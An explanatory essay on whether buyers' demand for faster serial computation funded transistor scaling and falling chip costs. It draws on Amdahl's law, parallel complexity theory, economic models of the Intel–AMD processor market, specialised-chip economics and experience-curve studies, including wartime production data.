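# Whether demand for faster serial computation drives hardware scaling and cost decline

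## Serial computation and the claim about demand

Serial computation is work in which each step needs the result of the step before, so the steps cannot run at the same time. Without a better method, the only way to finish such work sooner is to use a processor that runs the steps faster. For several decades up to the early 2000s, each generation of processors did serial work faster than the last, while transistors shrank and the price of computing fell. One explanation is that buyers wanted faster serial computation, and the money they paid for it financed smaller transistors and cheaper machines.

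The claim has no standard statement. Engineers, software executives and government advisers have argued for parts of it, usually while making some other point. It can be tested because single processors began improving more slowly in the mid-2000s, when Dennard scaling failed. Dennard scaling is the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power and can therefore switch faster without producing more heat. If demand for serial speed had been funding hardware progress, the slowdown should have affected investment, chip density and prices.

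### Serial and parallel work

Bill Dally, chief scientist of the graphics-chip maker Nvidia, explained parallel computation using the example of counting the words in a magazine column, the trade publication eWeek reported. One person can count all the words, or several people can count one paragraph each and add up their totals. Ten people need roughly a tenth of the time. Following the column's argument is harder to divide up, because the sixth paragraph may make no sense to someone who has not read the fifth. Ten people who each read one paragraph will not understand the whole column ten times sooner.

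A short program in Chowdhary's *Software-Hardware Evolution and birth of Multicore Processors* (2021) replaces each of 100 numbers in a list with a value computed from that number alone. No replacement depends on any other, so 100 processors could make all of them at once. If each new value depended instead on the new value just above it in the list, the program as written would have to go down the list in order. Such dependence also matters for single machine instructions. According to the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a processor cannot carry out a = b + c until it has finished the instructions that produce b and c. Designers use a lot of circuitry to find independent instructions to run together, with modest returns. The report gives peak rates of four instructions per clock cycle for Intel's Pentium and six for IBM's Power 7, but on many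 programs such processors sustain an average of only slightly more than one.

Buyers who ask for a "faster" computer may want lower latency, which is the time from the start of one task to its finish, or higher throughput, which is the total work finished per unit of time. Even on one processor, raising throughput can increase latency. When a program stalls while waiting for a disk, the operating system can switch to another program. The machine then gets more done per hour, but the switching delays each program a little.

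Adding processors easily raises throughput, because separate tasks or sets of data seldom need to wait for one another. Cutting the latency of a single program is harder, because someone has to divide it into parts and coordinate them, which the National Research Council describes as difficult even for the most advanced programmers. Only customers with long serial tasks have no alternative to a faster core. A scientist waiting for one simulation before planning the next cares about latency, while many banking systems need a high total of transactions. For cloud computing, the council recommended a larger number of slower processors, since making each transaction as fast as possible wastes power.

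### Amdahl's law

Most real programs mix the two kinds of work. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, argued that the serial part sets a limit on what parallel hardware can achieve, and the usual formula for that limit carries his name:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the serial share of the running time on one processor, and N is the number of processors. If the whole job takes one unit of time on one processor, then on N processors the serial part still takes s, and the rest takes at best (1 − s)/N. The speedup is the old total, 1, divided by the new total, s + (1 − s)/N.

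Suppose a job takes 60 minutes and s is 0.1, so six minutes are serial and 54 are parallel. On 64 processors, the parallel part shrinks to about 50 seconds and the job takes about 6.8 minutes, a speedup of about 8.8. Even with unlimited processors, the six serial minutes remain, so the speedup can't exceed 10. A faster core shortens both the serial and the parallel parts.

| Processors | Speedup at the original core speed | Speedup with every core twice as fast |
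|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| 64 | 8.8 | 17.5 |
| 128 | 9.3 | 18.7 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 20 |

Doubling the number of processors from 64 to 128 improves performance by less than 7%, while doubling the speed of the original 64 improves it by 100%.

Chowdhary gives an example that includes cost, again using a program that is one-tenth serial. A machine with 100 small cores runs it 9.17 times as fast as one small core does. A large core costs as much as ten small ones but is only twice as fast as one of them. Replacing ten small cores with one large core still raises the speedup to almost 17 at the same total cost, because it halves the time spent on the serial part, which dominates the running time. Someone whose work is nine-tenths parallel can therefore still have good reason to pay a lot for serial speed.

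How strongly Amdahl's law supports the claim about demand depends on s, the serial share of the work that people pay for, and the formula doesn't give that value. At s = 0.001, the maximum speedup is a thousandfold. The formula also assumes a fixed job, but people with more processors often run bigger jobs, such as a weather forecast on a finer grid. If the parallel part grows faster than the serial part, s falls and the maximum speedup rises. However, the formula leaves out the time that processors spend exchanging data, so real speedups are smaller than the calculated ones.

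### What complexity theory adds

Some work that looks serial can be done in parallel. Someone adding a long column of numbers keeps a running total, and each subtotal depends on the one before, but several people could add separate stretches of the column and combine the results. Complexity theorists study whether some problems stay serial under every possible method. P is the set of problems that one processor can solve in time polynomial in the problem's size. NC is the subset that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be efficiently translated into it, so if any P-complete problem were in NC, all of P would be.

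The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a network of logic gates given its inputs. Each gate needs the outputs of earlier gates, and *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the lack of any easy way to skip steps. Most theorists expect that P-complete problems such as this one have no very fast parallel methods, but nobody has proved it. *Quantum precomputation* (2025) dates the question to 1981 and reports that the relevant lower bounds have not improved for more than thirty years.

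Whether P equals NC remains open despite a remarkable year for theoretical computer science. In June 2026 five researchers proved that bipartite matching, the problem of pairing members of two groups when only some pairs are allowed, belongs to NC. A fast parallel method using random bits had existed since the 1980s, and the new result removes the need for randomness (Aaronson, 2026, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*). This settles the status of only one problem in P. In November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow finds no technique in it for separating the traditional complexity classes (Fortnow, 2026, *VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity blog). P versus NC is also absent from the 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that Fortnow lists from OpenAI's October catalogue (Fortnow, 2026,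 *OpenAI Math Collection*). In November, Blin, Couto and colleagues still counted as open the much weaker question of whether parallel hardware can speed up the circuit value problem by even a small power of its size (Blin, Couto et al., 2026, *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Graph Degeneracy and k-Core Decomposition*).

The theory gives only loose guidance on the economics of chips. P-completeness concerns how the hardest cases grow as problems get larger, and a P-complete problem may still run many times faster on 64 processors than on one. Membership of NC guarantees nothing on real machines, where communication, synchronisation, memory and energy impose limits that the theoretical models omit, as *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026) points out. Theorists have good grounds to believe that serial bottlenecks exist, but they cannot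 tell a chipmaker how much customers would pay to reduce them.

### Four quantities that share a name

Much of the confusion about what drove progress comes from the phrase "Moore's law". In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. The pace later slowed to a doubling about every two years. Moore was describing transistor count, and hardware scaling means growth in that count as transistors shrink. People also use "Moore's law" to mean three other things.

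Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Advertisers and journalists long treated it as a stand-in for performance, a practice the National Research Council calls misleading. Clock speed was growing more slowly than transistor count well before it stalled. In Chowdhary's figures for Intel processors, the 8086 of 1978 had 29,000 transistors and ran at 5 megahertz, and a Core 2 Duo of 2006 had 291 million and ran at 2.93 gigahertz. Over those 28 years, transistor count grew about ten-thousandfold, doubling every 2.1 years on average, while clock speed grew a little under six-hundredfold, doubling about every three years.

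Single-thread performance is how fast one core runs one sequence of instructions, and it is the usual measure of serial speed. Clock speed is only one of its ingredients:

running time = instructions / (instructions per cycle × cycles per second)

A designer can speed up a program without changing the clock rate, for example by using more transistors for caches (small, fast memories beside the core) so that the core waits less for data. Better compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, also help. The National Academies' *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) puts the doubling time of single-core performance at about two years for the decades up to the early 2000s. Transistor counts doubled at nearly the same pace, and the popular press came to call the performance doublings Moore's law as well.

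Price-performance is computing performance per dollar. It can improve when a chip gets faster at the same price, when the same chip gets cheaper, or when a buyer gets more cores for the money. A customer who needs throughput may see it rise in a year when single-thread performance hardly changes.

The claim about demand is that buyers' desire for single-thread performance leads to higher transistor counts and better price-performance. Using one name for all three merges the cause with its effects and makes the claim seem true by definition.

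### The claim in four premises

Put together from its parts, the argument runs as follows:

1. Valuable work depends on serial speed, and parallel hardware is a poor substitute for it.
2. Buyers pay for serial speed, and their money funds research and factories.
3. That investment makes transistors smaller and computing cheaper.
4. Without this demand, progress would have been much slower.

The main argument that serial speed matters is Amdahl's. Chowdhary adds that desktop users mostly care about one application at a time, and expects many applications to keep most of their functions sequential. Decades of software written for a single fast processor also tied customers to that kind of machine.

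Dally took the opposite view in a *Forbes* article, which Tom's Hardware summarised in *Nvidia: Moore's Law is Dead, Multi-core Not Future*. Dally wrote that doubling the number of processors makes many programs run twice as fast, whereas doubling the transistors in a serial processor adds little speed and uses a great deal of energy. Dally's employer sold parallel processors and stood to gain from this view, but the engineering argument does not depend on that. Dally also blamed forty years of serial programming practice and a shortage of programmers trained in anything else. If that is right, customers depended on serial speed partly out of habit, and parallel hardware would become a better substitute as they rewrote their software.

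It is easier to establish that buyers pay for speed. The National Research Council notes that chips from one production line vary in speed and that manufacturers charge less for the slow ones. It adds that companies want faster computers partly because they expect an advantage over competitors, and that programs written for one generation of machine may be unusable on a system a tenth as fast, which pushes owners to replace their hardware. It describes rising performance and growing sales as a "virtuous spiral". None of this isolates demand for serial speed, though, because a higher clock speed improves both latency and throughput. When ordinary computers had one processor, customers who wanted either had to buy the same machine.

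Economists divide between demand-pull and supply-push accounts of how investment leads to smaller transistors. In the demand-pull account, what buyers want directs and funds technical progress. The supply-push account holds that producers' technical opportunities set the pace of progress, and customers buy whatever is produced. Investment matters in both accounts because factories cost money, but economists disagree over whether more investment, sooner, would have shrunk transistors faster.

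Few people have explicitly defended the premise about what would have happened without this demand. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, came closest with a set of half-joking laws that Chowdhary reproduces, including "Software growth makes Moore's law possible." On this view, programs expand like a gas until they fill the machine, and the owner then needs a better one, which is why chips got faster at the same price instead of getting cheaper. The maxim includes no estimate of how slowly chips would have improved if software had stayed small. Larger programs also need more memory, so Myhrvold is describing demand for computing in general, of which serial speed was a part.

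### A strong version and a weak one

The strong version of the claim is that demand for serial speed was the main driver of hardware scaling and falling prices, and the weak version is that it was one driver among several. Writers who describe the cycle of faster chips and growing sales rarely say which version they mean.

If the strong version is true, investment should have weakened once manufacturers could no longer offer large gains in serial speed, because customers who had been buying mainly for those gains had less reason to replace their machines. Improvements in density and price-performance should then have slowed too. Continued heavy investment and steady scaling after the mid-2000s would count against the strong version, as would sales records showing that, even before then, most of the money came from customers who wanted something else, such as memory, low power or graphics.

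The test could be wrong in either direction. Transistors may become harder to shrink for physical reasons, and the resulting slowdown would look like a loss of demand. Conversely, new customers may have appeared just as the old ones lost interest. In that case, serial demand could have been the main source of money up to 2004, but progress would have needed it only until those customers appeared.

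The weak version is much harder to refute. A critic would have to show that customers who valued serial speed supplied a trivial part of the industry's revenue, that they would have bought the same machines at the same prices without any gain in serial speed, or that extra revenue had no effect on the pace of scaling or on costs.

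## How sales of faster processors paid for the next generation

Economics has a more formal counterpart to the National Research Council's "virtuous spiral" of rising performance and growing sales. In 1992 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described the life of a general purpose technology, meaning a product that many industries can use. Its first customers pay a high price for a crude version. The maker uses part of that money to make the product better and cheaper, which brings in customers who had no use for it before, and their purchases pay for another round of improvement. Most products run out of new customers or possible improvements after a few rounds, but a general purpose technology can keep going for decades because there is nearly always another industry that has yet to adopt it.

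*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) applies this cycle to processors. Computers were first used in a few areas where cost hardly mattered, such as military and space programmes. By 2018, people were using more than two billion personal computers. PC sales grew by an average of 9% a year between 2000 and 2010. By one estimate, processor performance has improved about 400,000-fold since 1971. Intel, the largest maker of PC processors, spent $183 billion on research and new factories in a single decade.

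The $183 billion covers 2008 to 2017, however, when serial speed was already improving more slowly. Intel could still spend about $18 billion a year when it had much less extra serial speed to sell. The total doesn't measure what buyers paid for serial speed before 2004.

The cycle depends on many kinds of customers buying the same chip. In 1969 Busicom, a Japanese company, asked Intel for a chip to run a calculator. Intel instead designed a programmable processor, the 4004, released in 1971, which other companies could use for other jobs by changing the software. From then on, customers with different needs could share the cost of improving one line of chips. Because they bought the same chips, it is also hard to tell which customers were paying for serial speed.

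A large potential market did not guarantee progress. In the 1910s the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive a sewing machine or other household appliances. Its sales might have financed ever better universal motors, but powerful motors stayed expensive, and manufacturers fitted a different motor to each appliance instead. Thompson and Spanuth attribute the difference between motors and computers mainly to how fast performance per dollar improved. On that account, sales could pay for improvements only when engineers had them within reach, so progress also depended heavily on the supply side.

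### What buyers would pay for a faster chip

In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) examined whether PC buyers paid for speed by separating it from everything else that sells a computer. They studied the PC processor market from 1993 to 2004, the last years before gains in serial speed slowed. Intel and its smaller rival AMD made 95% of the processors sold. Goettler and Gordon measured a chip's quality by its score on speed benchmarks, standard programs timed on different machines. PC processors generally had one core in those years, so a higher score meant a faster core. Desktop machines accounted for over 80% of sales, and customers cared more about speed than power use.

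Performance doubled about every seven quarters, though unevenly. A firm's fastest chip improved by more than 20% in nearly a fifth of quarters and did not improve at all in over a fifth. On average, Intel spent 11% of its revenue on research and AMD spent 20%, though AMD's research budget was about a quarter of Intel's in dollars.

Most of the revenue came from people who already had a computer. Replacements made up 82% of PC purchases in 2004, and owners upgraded about every 3.3 years. Processors hardly wear out, so a chip that Intel sold in 2000 competed with the chips it was selling in 2003, because the owner could keep using the old one for free. If Intel had stopped improving its processors, sales would have nearly stopped once most people had one. A big improvement widens the gap between the chips people own and the chips they could buy, which leads many of them to upgrade. Sales and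 prices then fall until further improvements widen the gap again.

Goettler and Gordon checked this reasoning by calculating what would happen if chips lost quality with age. They found that firms would improve their chips more slowly the faster the chips deteriorated, because customers would return to replace worn chips anyway.

The calculation comes from a structural model, a set of equations for how buyers and firms make decisions. The economists chose the unknown constants so that simulated markets would resemble the real one in prices, market shares, research spending and pace of improvement. A buyer's benefit from a new chip in the quarter of purchase is

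u = γq − αp + ξ + ε

Here q is the logarithm of the chip's speed and p is its price. The constant γ measures how much buyers care about speed, and α measures how much they mind spending a dollar. The term ξ covers brand preference and the inconvenience of switching, and ε is individual taste. The buyer pays p once but gets the benefit γq in every quarter of use. Each quarter, everyone compares buying now with keeping the old chip and waiting for something better or cheaper.

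The estimates are γ = 0.276 and α = 0.0131. Because q is a logarithm, making a chip 20% faster adds ln(1.2) × γ/α, or about $3.85, to its value in each quarter. If each quarter counts for 2.5% less than the one before, the total over four years is $51 in 2000 dollars. An average Intel processor cost about $220.

Buyers did pay for speed, but a 20% gain was far too small to persuade them to replace a working chip. They also faced the inconvenience of switching, estimated as equivalent to $48. A new chip has to be about 2.6 times as fast as the old one before the extra speed is worth $268 over four years, and buyers who expect better chips soon have reason to wait for a larger gain. In the simulations, the average upgrade made a buyer's processor about 3.6 times as fast.

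Goettler and Gordon then varied the buyers' tastes and solved the model again. When buyers cared more about speed or less about price, firms improved their chips faster, whether there were two competing firms or only one. This result comes closest to expressing in numbers the premise that buyers' money funds research, but the model's equations have firms respond to profit, so the opposite result was hardly possible.

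### How much progress the money bought

Given the preferences the model estimates for real buyers, Intel would have improved its chips 4.2% faster without competition from AMD, doubling performance in about 6.7 quarters instead of seven. A monopolist still has to improve on its own old chips to sell upgrades, and it earns more from each improvement because it can charge higher prices. Buyers would still have been worse off by about $12 billion a year, because prices would have been about 50% higher.

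The result depends on how many customers were replacing an old machine. With enough new customers, a monopolist would have had less need to persuade existing owners to upgrade and would have improved its chips more slowly than two competitors. Two firms would also have improved chips faster than one if buyers had cared much more about speed and much less about price, but the estimated preferences are far from that range.

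The table gives averages from the simulations. The "planner" is an imaginary decision-maker who sets prices and research budgets to maximise the combined benefit to buyers and firms.

| Market in the model | Average price | Industry research spending per quarter | Chance per quarter that the best chip gets 20% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | $194 | $830 million | 60% |
| Two firms like Intel | $147 | $652 million | 50% |
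| Intel alone | $297 | $1,672 million | 62% |
| Planner | $44 | $6,672 million | 87% |

Intel alone spends twice as much as Intel and AMD together and gets only slightly faster progress. AMD accounts for part of the difference, since it spends less and can catch up cheaply by learning from Intel. But the returns to research also fall steeply for a single firm. In the model, a firm with the best chip succeeds in a given quarter with probability

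ax / (1 + ax)

where x is its research spending in millions of dollars and a is 0.001 for Intel. Spending $1 billion in a quarter gives an even chance of a 20% improvement. It takes $2 billion to raise the chance to two in three, and $4 billion to raise it to four in five. No budget can buy more than one such improvement in a quarter.

If these numbers are roughly right, a fall in demand would have slowed progress by much less than it cut research budgets. The numbers are weak evidence for this, though, because Goettler and Gordon estimated the constant a from the data but chose the shape of the formula to keep the mathematics manageable.

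The simulations also suggest that demand for speed paid for the research without making it especially profitable. Compared with a market where no firm may improve its chips, innovation raises a monopolist's profits by 2.6% and lowers the combined profits of Intel and AMD by 13%. Buyers gain about 65% whether they face a monopolist or both firms. Intel and AMD might have preferred an agreement not to innovate, but each had to keep spending to stop the other from taking its customers.

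### Why the model leaves transistors out

The model makes the routine simplifying assumptions that the market has a fixed 400 million buyers, each firm sells one product at a time, and nobody resells used chips. A standard statistical test rejects the model, as usually happens with models of this kind. The data cover no period without AMD, so the monopoly result depends on the estimated tastes and costs rather than on an observed monopoly.

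The measure of quality is the more serious limitation for the claim about hardware scaling, because a benchmark score combines the effects of smaller transistors, better circuit design and higher clock speeds. In the model, research spending raises scores directly, with no separate step for shrinking transistors or building factories. Goettler and Gordon also assume that progress by chipmaking equipment companies had a constant influence throughout, although they cite earlier research which found that processor innovation depends partly on those companies.

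That influence seems to have changed midway through the period. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, reports that new generations of manufacturing technology arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and about every two years afterwards. Flamm traces the faster pace to a planning exercise sponsored by Sematech, a US research consortium that wanted to make American chipmakers more competitive. Some of the progress attributed in the model to Intel's and AMD's research budgets may therefore have come from suppliers and coordination across the industry.

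Memory chips sold in the largest volumes, and for years their makers were the first to use smaller transistors. Intel left the memory business in 1985 to concentrate on processors. By Flamm's comparison, its factories were three years behind the memory makers in 1991 and didn't catch up until 1997. People who bought a faster PC bought memory with it, so demand for PCs helped to pay for both. But for much of the period when serial speed was rising fastest, processor makers were adopting transistor sizes already in production for memory chips, which weighs against the strong version of the claim.

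### What chip prices reveal about clock speed

Hedonic regression is another way to look for the value of speed. An economist collects the prices of many chips along with their clock speeds, numbers of cores, cache sizes and other features, and estimates how much the price changes with one feature when the others stay the same. Processors suit the method because, as Flamm explains, a manufacturer may get a dozen models from a single design. The manufacturer tests the finished chips, sorts them by speed, power needs, usable cache and working features, and sells each group as a different product. So two chips with the same design can have different prices partly because one runs faster.

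The price difference doesn't directly measure what buyers would be willing to pay. Flamm points out that a feature can affect the price because buyers want it, because it costs more to produce, or both. Fast chips may be expensive partly because only a few of the chips cut from each silicon disc, or wafer, can run at the highest speed. Goettler and Gordon's $51 estimate is more useful here because their model separates buyers' tastes from production costs, though the estimate is for benchmark speed, not clock speed alone.

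For later years, economists have mostly used hedonic regressions to estimate how fast prices fell for a chip of given quality. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) observe that Intel's posted prices changed much less over a chip's life as the 2000s went on, and they doubt that official price indexes still captured the real trend. Flamm disagrees.

Part of the dispute is about what determines a processor's price. An earlier version of the work by Byrne and colleagues described each chip by its benchmark score and power use. Two economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Sawyer and So, added other features to a similar regression, and Flamm reports that these clearly helped explain prices even when the benchmark score was included. Whether the added features mattered to buyers or only affected production costs, a regression with the score alone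 would misstate how much of the price was payment for speed.

Goettler and Gordon's data stop at the end of 2004, so they cannot be used to tell whether buyers came to value speed less after that. The economists do note that the growth of mobile computing and server farms made customers pay attention to power consumption as well. Intel's revenue is also a poor guide to how much buyers valued speed. According to Flamm, Intel began a determined effort around 2010 to raise its profit margins, with higher average prices central to the plan and a much weaker AMD to compete against. Customers could therefore have paid more per chip because of Intel's market power, even if they cared no more about speed than before.

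### The cycle in reverse

If sales of better chips fund further improvement, smaller improvements should bring in less money. Thompson and Spanuth argue that this began to happen to general-purpose processors after the mid-2000s. In their account, the most important outside cause was probably technical, and the slowdown did not start with customers losing interest. Manufacturers were running into physical limits, and smaller transistors no longer gave them much higher clock speeds.

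Customers responded to the slowdown by replacing their devices less often. In 2016 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that people were replacing their PCs every five or six years, up from every four. A company with 6,000 PCs buys 1,500 a year if it replaces each one after four years, but only 1,000 if it waits six. Americans also kept their phones longer, upgrading every 23 months on average in 2014 and every 31 months in 2018. Goettler and Gordon's upgrade cycle would lead us to expect this, because if owners wait for a chip that is several times faster, slower progress means a longer wait.

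When buyers replace fewer processors, chipmakers have a harder time covering the fixed costs of a new generation, and those costs were rising. Over about a decade, Intel's spending on research and factories grew from 60% of the direct cost of producing its chips to more than 100%. Intel lengthened the interval between generations from two years to three, which spread the fixed costs over more sales but delayed the next improvement.

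Intel still spent $25 billion on research and factories in 2017, almost 40% of its revenue and well above its average for the decade. The reversal that Thompson and Spanuth describe is a shortage of money relative to the cost of each generation. Intel's continued spending counts against the strong version of the claim, unless customers with other needs had started paying for it.

Some customers also switched from general-purpose processors to specialised chips, which do a narrower range of work but can do it much faster, often by running many calculations in parallel. A small number of users have to cover the whole cost of designing such a chip. While general-purpose processors were improving quickly, they could soon overtake a specialised one.

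Thompson and Spanuth model the choice by comparing two ways of spending the same money. A user can buy one specialised chip, with constant performance Pₛ, or a series of general processors, which start at performance Pᵤ and improve by a fraction λ each year. If T is the number of years for which the two options cost the same, the specialised chip does more work in that time when

Pₛ / Pᵤ > (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT), with r = ln(1 + λ)

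The right-hand side is the average performance of the general processors over the T years, as a multiple of their performance at the start.

Suppose a specialised chip is twice as fast as today's general processor and costs about $30 million to design and $50 per copy to make. If the designer produces a million, each costs $80. A general processor costs about $100, including its share of fixed costs, and its owner keeps it for four years. That is $25 a year, so $80 would pay for 3.2 years of general processors. From 2000 to 2004, general processors gained 48% a year in performance per dollar. At that rate, their average performance over 3.2 years is twice what it was at the start, so the specialised chip only breaks even at a million copies, and a designer who expected to sell fewer had no reason to begin.

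Thompson and Spanuth use an improvement rate of 8% a year for 2008 to 2013. At that rate, general processors take nearly 17 years to average twice their initial performance. A specialised chip that is twice as fast at the start can therefore cost as much as 17 years' worth of general processors, about $420, and still break even, which takes a production run of only 81,000. At the earlier rate of improvement, a run of about that size would have made sense only for a chip roughly 100 times as fast as a general processor.

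Hardly anyone would keep a chip for 17 years, so the exact threshold means little. The 8% comes from the official price index that Byrne and colleagues dispute, and a higher rate would raise the threshold. The calculation also omits the cost of rewriting software, which Thompson and Spanuth put at about $11 per line of code. That adds about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines and about $500 million for one the size of Microsoft Office. Specialised chips become worthwhile for smaller groups of users when general processors improve more slowly, though the size of this effect is less certain than its direction.

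Supercomputers provide some evidence that users switched to specialised processors. Until 2010 only a handful of the world's 500 fastest machines used them. The share of newly listed machines that used them then rose by about three percentage points a year, and in 2018 specialised processors contributed more of the added performance than general-purpose ones.

Many of the users who can't move to specialised hardware have serial work. Databases are a large market, but their transactions arrive unpredictably and may depend on one another. If an account holds $125 and two people each try to withdraw $100, a bank that checks both requests in parallel against the same balance will approve both. An expert told Thompson and Spanuth that no specialised chip for such databases was in wide use, although the demand would easily have justified the design cost. These customers still want faster general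 processors. They used to share the cost of improving those processors with gamers, scientists and everyone else who bought the same chips, and their share grows each time a group moves to specialised hardware.

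## Whether larger demand lowers the cost of computing

Larger sales can make each chip cheaper. A new chip factory costs about $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024). That comes to $200 per chip if the factory makes 100 million chips over its life, but only $20 if it makes a billion. Larger sales also give a manufacturer practice, which reduces waste, and money for research into smaller transistors. The claim that demand for serial speed drives scaling and lowers costs holds only if these effects are large and customers who wanted serial speed caused a good part of them.

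### Moore's cost curve

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), the article that gave rise to Moore's law, was mainly about cost. Moore observed that a simple circuit cost about the same to make however many components it had, because it used the same piece of silicon and package. Doubling the number of components therefore nearly halved the cost of each one. But circuits with more components were more likely to contain a fault, and beyond a certain number of components, the cost of discarding faulty circuits outweighed the saving.

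Suppose a circuit costs $10 to make, however many components it has. If it has 10 components and every circuit works, each component costs $1. If it has 50 components and half the circuits work, each working circuit costs $20 and each component in it costs 40 cents. If it has 200 components and only one circuit in 20 works, each working circuit costs $200 and each component in it costs $1 again.

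In 1962 the cost per component was lowest in circuits with about 10 components, and by 1965 the number was 50. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much as in 1965. Customer demand plays a small part in this forecast. Moore thought that raising yields, the share of circuits that work, would take engineering effort but no new fundamental research. He did assume that manufacturers could sell the larger circuits in moderate quantities, and he suggested spreading the engineering cost over several identical circuits.

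Manufacturers had difficulty selling identical circuits from 1965 to 1968 because large systems needed many specialised parts. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002) draws on Moore's later account of this period, in which he recalled discussing how to design and make several hundred new types of circuit every week, in batches of only 10 to 100. Calculators and memory chips solved this problem. A calculator needed only four circuits and sold in large numbers, while memory chips were easy to design and worked in any machine.

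Manufacturers could not have used the cheapest circuit size without demand for large numbers of identical chips. But neither calculators nor memory sold mainly on serial speed.

### Experience curves

Moore's curve compares circuits of different sizes at one moment. An experience curve describes how the cost of one product falls as its makers gain practice. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed in 1936 that unit cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles:

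c = c₀Z^(−b)

Here c is the cost of one unit, Z is the total number made so far, c₀ is the cost of the first unit and b measures the effect of experience. Each doubling of Z reduces the cost by 1 − 2^(−b), which is 20% if b is 0.32. In that case, if the thousandth unit costs $100, the two-thousandth costs $80 and the four-thousandth costs $64.

Practice in chip factories mostly raises the yield, the share of chips that work. Irwin and Klenow (1994) report in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that as much as 90% of a new chip's early output can be faulty, and that engineers can get this below 10% by adjusting the process after each production run. If every chip costs the same to make, faulty or not, going from 10% working to 90% working cuts the cost of a good chip by about 89%.

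Irwin and Klenow studied seven generations of DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, using quarterly shipments by 32 companies between 1974 and 1992. They had data on prices but not costs, so they inferred costs from market shares, assuming that companies with larger shares charge larger markups. Costs fell by about 20% on average with each doubling of experience. A company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from another company making one. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* found smaller effects in the same industry after allowing for companies that made several products.

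Experience with one generation of chips seldom made the next one cheaper. Making 4-kilobit chips helped companies make 16-kilobit chips, and 256-kilobit chips helped with one-megabit chips, but Irwin and Klenow found no significant benefit in the other five cases. This weakens the claim that demand drives hardware scaling, because scaling consists of moving to new generations. Large sales could make an existing chip cheaper sooner but do little to bring forward its successor, except by paying for research and factories.

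### Why it is hard to separate sales from time

Costs can follow an experience curve even if experience has no effect on them. Suppose outside progress halves the cost of a chip every two years, while cumulative output happens to double every year. Each doubling of output then coincides with a 29% fall in cost. More generally, if cost falls at a steady rate m and cumulative output grows at a steady rate g, then

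c = c₀e^(−mt) and Z = Z₀e^(gt), so c = c₀(Z/Z₀)^(−m/g)

The last expression is an experience curve with b = m/g, although output did nothing to reduce the cost.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested several rules for forecasting costs on records of 62 technologies, including transistors and DRAM. They fitted each rule to the early years of each record and used it to forecast the later years. Wright's rule, based on cumulative output, forecast costs best, but a rule based only on time did nearly as well. Output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so the two rules made similar predictions. A rule that combined output and time fitted the early years well but forecast badly, which Nagy and colleagues took as a sign that the two influences are hard to separate.

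Irwin and Klenow had the same difficulty. When they added a steady time trend to their equations, the average learning rate fell only to 18%, but some individual estimates changed much more. The learning rate dropped from 18% to 1% for one-megabit chips and rose from 19% to 32% for four-megabit chips.

Cheaper chips also sell better, so falling costs cause output to rise as well as the other way round. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a model by the economist William Nordhaus to calculate the resulting error. Let a be the rate at which outside progress lowers costs, and d the rate at which demand would grow if prices stayed the same. Let ε be the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the true effect of experience is b, an economist who compares only costs and cumulative output will measure

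measured b = (a + bd) / (d + εa)

Suppose experience has no effect on cost, so the true b is 0. Let a be 0.3 a year, d be 0.1 a year and ε be 1.8, the value Irwin and Klenow used for memory chips. The measured b is then 0.3/(0.1 + 1.8 × 0.3), or about 0.47, which wrongly implies that each doubling of output cuts cost by 28%.

People in the industry often gave 28% as the learning rate for chips. Irwin and Klenow traced the figure to a US Commerce Department report that compared average prices with total output from 1964 to 1975 and controlled for no other factors. The example's exact match with this figure depends on the values chosen for a and d, but a comparison this simple could have produced 28% whether or not experience reduced costs.

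### Evidence from wartime production

Separating the two effects requires a period when output changed for reasons unrelated to cost and did not grow steadily. Lafond and colleagues used American military production in the Second World War, when orders depended mainly on what the armed forces needed and output of many products shot up, levelled off and then fell. Ford's production of the M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. But the labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously, as expected if cumulative output matters more than the current rate of production.

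| Wartime records | Fall with each doubling of cumulative output | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

The time trend covers progress that did not depend on how much of a product its makers had already built. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version of the study, concludes that experience and outside progress were important "in roughly similar proportions". The contract prices are the weakest evidence. When Lafond and colleagues gave each branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original result.

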